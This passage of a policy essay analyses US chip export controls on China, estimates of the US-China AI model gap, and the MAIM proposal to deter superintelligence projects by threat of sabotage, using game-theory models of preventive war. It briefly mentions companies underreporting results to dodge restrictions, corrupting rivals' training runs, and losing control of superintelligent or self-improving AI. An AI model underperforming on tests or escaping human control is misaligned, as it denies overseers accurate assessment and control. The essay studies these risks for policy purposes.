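A government could avoid much of this loss by making its first response limited and reversible. The American network that detected the Soviet bomb in 1949 had already raised 111 alerts that turned out to have natural causes. The United States could tolerate these false alarms because an alert led to more checks rather than war. An AI trigger could likewise lead first to an inspection or a short delay before a model's release.

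A correct alarm may also come too late. Suppose a ministry believes AI will become dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours and needs 12 months to impose restrictions. If time horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in March 2025, it should set its trigger at about 300 hours. But if they double every 3.6 months, as METR now reports, AI will go from 300 hours to 1,000 in about six months, and the restrictions will arrive about six months late. The ministry should have set the trigger at about 100 hours, when many people would have thought it was overreacting.

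A government might also track the wrong measure. A government that waited for AI to complete very long tasks alone, as in *AI 2027*, could have missed the acceleration in AI research that METR found at Anthropic. Even with the right measure, officials might not agree that AI had reached the threshold, as in Two Moonshots, where the company that claimed to have AGI was also asking for government help. A company that expected restrictions would instead have an incentive to report weaker results or delay its tests.

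A disaster would be harder to dispute. In the scenario The Corked Bottle, an accident such as widespread damage to infrastructure persuades governments to sign a treaty restricting AGI. But the harm has already happened by then, and both the United States and China go on to evade the treaty because the potential advantage from AGI is so large. Earlier signs leave more time to act but are easier to explain away, as CIA analysts did with the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld.

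Officials may also see the agreed sign, accept that it is real and still do nothing, because restrictions would be expensive or a rival might not adopt them. A law could name the person who must act and require a public explanation for any refusal. This would make the sign harder to ignore, but also harder to replace if the government found it had chosen the wrong one.

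## US controls on chip exports to China

The US government restricted exports of AI chips to China without waiting for a warning sign. It issued its first rules on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. With four years of results, these controls are the best test so far of whether a government can steer a shift of power caused by AI in advance.

### Why chips

Building AI takes skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power. People can emigrate, and anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computing power comes from physical chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside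 the processor. Until recently, two South Korean companies and one American one made nearly all of it. Most of these companies depend on American technology, so the United States can set conditions on what they sell.

Outsiders can also count a country's chips, at least roughly, by methods that would not work for its algorithms. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* studies a data centre in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

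A smuggler can hide a few chips in ordinary cargo, and a Chinese developer can rent chips in another country without importing any. Some researchers want to build chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing agreements, but the US controls rely on licences and inspections.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning three weeks before the first rules. The United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but Sullivan said it should now keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The Commerce Department also said that China could use the chips for weapons and surveillance.

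Under the 2022 rules, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded both of two thresholds. The first was computing power, measured as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The second threshold was the speed at which a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the computing power of its best chips but had slower connections. The rules also restricted chipmaking equipment, and those restrictions have mattered more in the long run.

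In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. It also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, and according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, factories now needed a licence to make chips for them. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's score, but its very fast memory made it good at running trained models. The United States did not restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory itself until December 2024, by which time Huawei had a stockpile.

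### The worldwide rule and the reversals

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, and most companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Close allies faced few limits, while most other countries could import only a set amount. The department wanted to let buyers who accepted security conditions get chips, and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

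On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future". The administration took eighteen months to issue the replacement.

The administration also reversed its policy on particular chips. In April 2025 it considered the H20 too dangerous to sell freely and required a licence for it. Nvidia sold none in China in the following quarter. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume. In December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the computing power of the H20, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, describes this policy as case-by-case review.

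The replacement rule came on 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. Since 2023 any company with its headquarters in China had needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore, and the department repeated this in May 2026. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. The new rule, as a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes it, tries to stop this in two ways:

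- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except to data centres that American companies operate there.
- Data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing access to American chips. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

Reuters reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the old rule went unenforced. The administration was still divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips, but that the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National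 Security Council had written the new rule.

### China's computing power

In early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent, though the database covered only a minority of the world's total. The gap in computing power is wider for new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

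Memory supply limits Huawei's chip production. About half of its 2026 chips use slower memory that China makes in large quantities. Of the 750,000 that need high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI estimates that roughly 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

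Smuggled chips add to China's supply, but nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would fill Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia almost twice. SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about fourteen times the capacity of the Huawei site.

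The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants the controls kept, warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, that many H200s would have over three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. The Council also writes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia ships in 2026.

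### The lag between Chinese and American models

China is much closer to the US in the quality of its best models. Epoch AI rates models on an index compiled from many tests. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office, estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. The two also emphasised different skills. DeepSeek V4 scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, against 99 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 32 per cent on a set of hacking challenges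 where GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent.

CAISI combined the results into chess-style ratings of 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4. On that scale, if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Both could be accurate, because the percentage gap shrinks on any test where all the leading models score close to the maximum.

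In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American ones at some programming tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release contradicted estimates that American models were six to twelve months ahead. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month on one independent index, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). British and American government testers found it far behind American models at exploiting software flaws.

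The estimated lag between Chinese and American models also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The lag is nine months if measured from the American model that scored just below it, three months if measured from the one just above it, and six months if measured from April, when a straight line between the two American scores reaches 105. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines, which CAISI also uses.

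A constant lag in months can also mean a growing gap in capability. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, a model seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model with the same lag can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

### What would have happened without the controls

Measuring what the controls achieved requires knowing how far behind China would be without them. No comparable country was exempt from the controls, and Epoch AI's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the controls began. Without them, the lag might still have been seven months, because American companies had more money and an earlier start, or it might have vanished.

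The controls were also much weaker as enforced than as written, so the record doesn't show what full enforcement would have achieved. Chinese developers trained models on H800s they had bought legally, on smuggled chips and on chips they rented in Southeast Asia.

Chinese developers also learned from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This takes far less computing than developing the same abilities independently. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to make up for the shortage of chips (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)).

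Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue that the US lead in months is the wrong measure for deciding whether American companies can safely slow down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. A rival that relies heavily on distillation will stay close behind a fast leader but won't easily overtake one that slows down. This is a good point, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from each source.

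The best evidence of what tighter controls might do is a forecast by Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The average age of its newest model would then rise from three months to six or more. This delay understates the effect of the controls, because Moonshot would also have fewer chips to develop each new model.

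### Two readings of DeepSeek

Both sides cite DeepSeek more than any other case. In January 2025 its R1 model came close to matching the best American models, and share prices fell around the world. R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek had trained on 2,048 H800 chips. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, or $5.6 million in total.

| What happened | Supporters of the controls | Critics of the controls |
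|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used H800s | The chips came through a gap that the government closed in 2023, so better rules would have stopped it | Weaker chips turned out to be good enough |
| The final run cost $5.6 million | The figure leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the price of the chips, and costs were falling everywhere | Scarcity forced engineers to find cheaper methods |
| CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, but eight months behind | The United States has kept its lead | Much of the world may prefer a cheaper model that anyone can download |

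DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips, which supports one part of the case for the controls. DeepSeek's efficiency is also a weak argument against them, because a company that can do more with each chip gains more from having many chips. Critics of the controls are probably right that scarcity encouraged some of DeepSeek's inventions, but American companies could read its papers and use the same methods on far larger clusters.

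They have a stronger argument about the chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them, and suggests that the centre of AI development could move from the United States to China. Without the controls, Chinese developers would have had less reason to put up with Huawei's chips, whose software Epoch AI calls bug-prone and poorly documented. A Huawei executive has said that Chinese firms have largely overcome the American curbs. Huawei benefits if people believe this claim, but its production figures don't support it.

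### How long a lead in resources lasts

If a leader has ten times as much to spend on AI as its rival, the time the rival needs to match what the leader can do today depends partly on how fast AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

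If the cost of AI work of a given quality falls by a factor of c each year, a rival with 1/r of the leader's budget can run the leader's current volume of that work after ln(r)/ln(c) years. With r = 10 and c = 13, that is 2.30/2.56, or 0.90 years (about 11 months).

The answer depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches that level, then more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall only five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

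| How fast costs fall | Yearly fall | Delay for a rival with a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rate just after AI reaches a level | 75-fold | 6 months |
| Average | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Rate two years later | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| Better algorithms alone | 3-fold | 25 months |

The last row may be the most relevant to China. Part of the usual fall in cost comes from better chips, which the controls withhold. A country that had to keep using the same hardware would benefit only from better algorithms, and would need more than two years instead of 11 months for the same fall in cost. China's position is in between, since Huawei's chips are improving. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar, which often matters more than computing power for running models.

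All of this applies only to running models. The rival must already have a model as good as the leader's, whether it trained, copied or downloaded one, and training a leading model still takes an enormous cluster. By the end of the 11 months, the leader can also run ten times as much of the same work as before, so if both pay the same prices, it can still run ten times as much as the rival. This lead is worth most where being first matters, as in finding flaws in a rival's software before the rival repairs them. It is worth much less in medicine or education, where work done a year later is nearly as useful.

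### A shift delayed and partly moved

American officials foresaw the shift earlier than governments did in most of the other cases, and they acted before ChatGPT was released. They also correctly identified China as the rival. But they did not know how much a shortage of chips would hold China back, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 surprised people who had tracked the gap between American and Chinese AI for years.

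Chip exports gave the US a better means of control than any available for the atomic bomb. In 1946 the Soviet Union could find its own uranium once it looked hard enough, but China still cannot make enough good memory chips despite spending heavily on chipmaking.

The government used this control early but left gaps open for a long time. Nvidia could sell the H800 for a year, Huawei could buy foreign memory until December 2024, and renting chips abroad stayed largely unrestricted until November 2026. None of these delays came from a failure to foresee what AI would do. Officials knew about rented computing when they wrote the worldwide rule in January 2025, but their successors set it aside without replacing it, which is the kind of failure the weak form of the claim predicts.

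The controls have probably delayed the shift. Their clearest effect is on how much AI China can run, which Pruet and colleagues' National Inference Compute would measure. They seem to have set back China's best models by months, though the effect could be close to zero if China would have trailed by seven months anyway. They do not seem to have changed who leads, because the United States was ahead before they began.

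The controls also led Chinese developers to rely partly on data centres in Malaysia and Thailand, smuggled memory, distillation and Huawei. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against several of these at once, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that Chinese developers were in serious trouble. The result is not yet clear, because the overseas data centres have until about mid-February 2027 to get their licences.

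The delay will also get harder to maintain. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, though it expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei plans to stack its circuits vertically by then, which would fit more computing power into each chip without the machines ASML cannot sell to China.

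## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threat of sabotage

A more drastic proposal than withholding hardware through export controls is to disable the AI a rival is building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and that this threat should keep every state from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

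### How the threat would work

The argument has three steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, or it might lose control of what it has built. Either outcome would endanger every other state.
2. Rival states will therefore sabotage a project that looks close to succeeding.
3. Every state can foresee this, so none makes the attempt.

Sabotage could begin covertly, for example by corrupting a training run so that the model is defective. If that failed, a state could turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might threaten Chinese data centres with cyberattacks, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond to an American project in the same way. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first,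 so it would have little to lose by stopping everyone else.

Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM both as a prediction of what states will do anyway and as something governments should strengthen. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) separates the two claims. The prediction holds only if China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, China chooses sabotage over accepting that, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a third world war. If each step had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the prediction would have about a 34 per cent chance of coming true. The recommendation is that the two countries increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. A government that accepted the recommendation but doubted the prediction would have to build up the threat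 deliberately instead of assuming that it already exists.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack, which it could hardly overlook. Under MAIM, it has to act against a research project before any harm has happened. It must be able to do four things for the threat to be believable:

- See the project. It needs to know which data centres a rival is using and what for.
- Judge how near the project is to success. A strike years too early looks like unprovoked aggression, and a strike a week too late may achieve nothing.
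- Stop the project for long enough to matter, and stop it again if the rival restarts.
- Keep retaliation limited, so that the rival accepts the loss instead of starting a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the proposal requires security at the leading AI projects to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to observe the projects and interfere with them. It is hard to see why a company would aim for that level of security, or how it would know it had reached it.

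### Why an expected shift can cause a war

States have often attacked because they feared a rival's rise, but it is hard to explain why they don't make a deal instead. War is destructive, so there should always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy a tenth of its value. Fighting is then worth 0.54 to the stronger state and 0.36 to the weaker one, so both are better off with any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 0.54 and 0.64.

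James Fearon, who doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence, argued in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* that two states may fight because they can't commit themselves to keeping a settlement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this problem explains several kinds of war that look different, including preventive attacks and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger. A weak state that expects to become strong can offer its rival a generous share today, but it can't bind itself not to demand more once it is strong. The rival can see this coming and may fight while it still has the advantage. In Powell's model, bargaining breaks down when the shift of power in one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

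This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The states in Powell's model have complete information about each other, and he points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. An accurate forecast of a rival's rise can therefore bring a war closer. Similarly, Zaidi and Dafoe suspected that American overconfidence about the Soviet bomb may have weakened the case for attacking the Soviet Union in the late 1940s.

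### When a declining state attacks

A simple model shows how likely a shift has to be before an attack makes sense. Two states dispute a stake that yields 1 unit of value every period forever. The declining state would win a war today with probability p. Power shifts next period with probability q, which would reduce that state's probability of winning by s. The state values each period at a fraction d of the one before, and a war would cause it a one-time loss of c.

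1. A war now decides who gets the stake for good. A payment of 1 every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) today, so war is worth p/(1 − d) − c to the declining state.
2. The most the rising state can offer this period is the whole stake, which is worth 1.
3. From the next period, the two states divide the stake in proportion to their strength. The declining state expects p − qs each period, which is worth d(p − qs)/(1 − d) today.
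4. The declining state attacks if p/(1 − d) − c is greater than 1 + d(p − qs)/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives dqs > (1 − d)(1 − p + c).

If d is 0.9, s is 0.3, p is 0.6 and c is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The declining state then attacks if the chance of the shift is above about 19 per cent. At 20 per cent, for example, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.054, so the state attacks. At 10 per cent it is only 0.027, so the state does not.

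These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, that power can shift only once, that both states know all the numbers, that no promise is binding, and that neither state minds risk for its own sake. In Powell's model, by contrast, the shift is certain, and war permanently destroys part of the stake rather than imposing a fixed, one-time cost. The two models give the same condition only if war costs nothing. The last row of the table uses Powell's kind of cost and adds the chance q.

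| Change to the example | Chance of a shift above which the state attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The shift would take half as long to arrive | 11% |
| The state's present chance of winning is 40%, not 60% | 26% |
| War destroys a tenth of the stake for ever | 56% |

A faster shift makes war more likely because the rising state has less time to appease its rival with concessions. This is one reason to worry about an intelligence explosion. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) finds that slow, persistent shifts can also cause wars, sometimes after a delay, which a model with a single shift cannot capture.

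Lasting damage makes war less likely, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than a tenth of what the two sides were fighting over. Suppose it would destroy half, and that the declining state is certain to lose all its power if it waits. If we count the damage as Powell does, attacking is worth 3 units and waiting is worth 5.5, so the state waits. Waiting is worth more because even a much stronger rival would rather leave the state something than fight such a war. But a rival with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to take everything while suffering almost no damage. Waiting would then be worth only the 1 unit the state can get this period, so it would attack. The case for a preventive war between nuclear powers therefore depends heavily on whether their leaders believe that superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons.

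### What happens when rivals cannot see clearly

In Powell's example of preventive war, power shifts by itself, as it might through faster economic growth, whereas a state chooses to start a superintelligence project. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the result changes when the shift is a choice. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, if rivals can see every military investment, no state will make one large enough to provoke an attack, so neither the shift nor the war happens. Supporters of MAIM hope for this outcome.

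War becomes possible when rivals cannot see what a state is doing. The state may be tempted to arm in secret, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack on ambiguous evidence, even if the state isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Denials do little to reassure rivals, because Iran would call its nuclear programme peaceful whether or not it was, and an AI company would call a new data centre commercial whether or not a government planned to use it for something else.

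Mistaken attacks could easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose one large training run in ten is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency recognises 80 per cent of these but wrongly suspects 20 per cent of the others. Out of 100 large training runs, it would correctly suspect 8 and wrongly suspect 18. If a government attacked on every suspicion, more than two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary projects.

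### Looking into a data centre

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a data centre has, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but finding out what the computers are doing is much harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that even its testers measure its abilities imprecisely. Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 trailed American models differed widely even though anyone could download and test it, whereas a spy agency would have to judge a model it had never used.

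The most dangerous kind of progress, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, might also be the hardest to detect. A company whose systems did this could progress rapidly with the chips it already had, and its buildings and electricity use might look the same as before. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company gave it access.

Even a government with good intelligence would have to decide when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that deterrence requires clearly communicated red lines that states can monitor. A limit on the number of chips in one place would be fairly easy to monitor, but it would also apply to ordinary commercial data centres. A ban on AI that improves itself would address the danger more directly, but companies have been handing research over to AI gradually, and nobody has said how much of it AI would have to lead before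 a rival should attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and propose that states distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, using inspections to tell them apart. Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that this would help a great deal, since open projects are easier to deter. But disagreement over inspections helped defeat the Baruch Plan, and inspections would be even harder to accept under MAIM because each side would openly be looking for targets. Checks built into chips might reveal less, if engineers can make them work. Two governments that trusted each other enough to allow any of this might also agree on limits, and would then have less need to threaten sabotage.

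### If sabotage fails or escalates

Sabotage may delay a project without ending it. Suppose a project needs twelve months of work, and a rival sabotages it every four months, destroying three months of progress each time. The project gains only one month in each cycle but still finishes after about three years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether governments could keep up such sabotage, and warns that they may not develop the methods quickly enough. Large training runs could be relatively easy to disrupt, but if developers learned to get the same results from many small runs, a saboteur would have far more targets to find.

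The United States and China also have good reasons to protect their data centres against the attacks that MAIM depends on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence over racing because mutual threats would slow both sides down. But they warn that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage infeasible. If the leading projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten them only with missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

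The threat of a missile strike may be hard to believe. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders might therefore ignore the danger while a limited response was still possible and take it seriously only when they felt they had to do something extreme.

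Hendrycks and his co-authors propose two ways to limit escalation. States could agree on an escalation ladder, a clear sequence of responses that lets each side know what the other will do next and keeps it from mistaking limited sabotage for the start of a war. They could also build data centres in remote places, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and his co-authors stress that they are describing how states are likely to behave, not calling for attacks.

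An escalation ladder would help only if both sides understood it the same way, which is doubtful for cyberattacks whose source and purpose may be unclear for days. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players who blamed China for an attack by AI agents wanted to treat it as an act of war. Placing data centres far from people would save lives in an attack, but it would also make an attack easier to order. That would strengthen deterrence if the other side was paying attention, but otherwise make war more likely.

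In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. He doubts the threats would be credible and expects intelligence about a rival's progress to be unreliable. Frelinger and Mueller also prefer resilience. Their strategy includes developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, which would be useful whether or not anyone could stop the rival from building them.

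### Root's game models

MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to be enough, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that the United States and China might carry out the threat. The RAND paper models the two countries as players in a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, played once. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it, so both sabotage.

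Two countries may sabotage each other even when both would be better off cooperating. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages. Both therefore choose sabotage, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had cooperated.

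Root then adds the possibility of wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. One possible explanation is that the winner of a race to AGI might be too strong for anyone to punish.

The countries cooperate only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. In the invented example, suppose each country that chooses sabotage creates a danger that leaves each country 2 points worse off. Cooperation then becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 − 2, or 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the rival sabotages, the country gets −3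 by sabotaging too and −2 by cooperating.

The result depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be. If they expected the shared danger to lower their payoff by only half a unit, they would still gain from sabotage. Research on the risks of AI is therefore useful in diplomacy, because evidence that convinced both governments could change what each wants to do. However, the models have only two main players, and private companies, not governments, built the leading American systems.

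### How a leader could reassure its rivals

In the model of preventive war, a declining state decides whether to attack based on how likely it thinks a shift of power is, so a leading state might avoid an attack by changing that belief. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja ignore the possibility of building trust deliberately when they claim that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence.

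An adversary might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states' independence. Suppose the adversary gives each of these a 60 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then about 22 per cent, which is above the 19 per cent tipping point for attacking in the worked example. Even partial reassurance from the United States could prevent a war. If it lowered the last figure from 60 to 50 per cent, the total would fall to 18 per cent and the adversary would not attack.

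Reassuring an adversary becomes much harder if it is already sure that the United States will gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world. A country that expects to gain 100 units from domination will not keep a promise to avoid a penalty of 10. The adversary may also believe that current American leaders are peaceful but worry about their successors, or about what so much power would do to anyone who held it.

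Patell and Guest therefore find that some familiar ways of showing good intentions would work badly:

- Spending money to prove sincerity. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it builds its AI, so it would gladly pay too.
- Making public promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might be too weak to do so.
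- Building AI that refuses to help attack other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and an adversary would have to be sure that the United States had no secret model without these limits.

A more promising idea is for the United States to put something valuable under another country's control, which it would lose if it broke its promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But no American government would accept such an arrangement today, and even if one did, the United States might be able to take the chips back by force, or might become so rich that it no longer cared about losing them.

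Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures in the near term. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, and include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that specify how AI models should behave. Some of these measures could backfire. For instance, new rules for AI weapons might convince adversaries that such weapons were about to arrive.

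Keeping chips abroad would have much the same effect as MAIM, because in both cases the leading country remains vulnerable to others. The main difference is that a leading country that kept chips abroad would be choosing this vulnerability and could negotiate the terms. Other countries would then have less need to hack its systems and guess at what they found.

### The three risks of a race

Rendall et al. identify three dangers in racing to superintelligence. The United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or the people who build superintelligence could lose control of it. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third could leave even the winner worse off than if nobody had raced.

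A race could cause a war even if neither side planned a preventive attack. Countries might let AI make more military decisions, perhaps including decisions about nuclear weapons, because people were too slow. Since AI capabilities are hard to compare, each side might enter a crisis believing it would win. A hidden cyberattack could make this worse, because a government might not know that a rival had already disabled some of its forces. The covert sabotage that MAIM relies on would require the same kind of access to a rival's computers, although the targets would be different.

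Racing also makes loss of control more likely, because it leaves less time for safety research and makes the two sides less willing to work together on it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. MAIM is supposed to remove that temptation by ensuring that nobody can win. But a government that feared sabotage might move its project to a hidden or heavily defended site, where outside experts could not check its safety.

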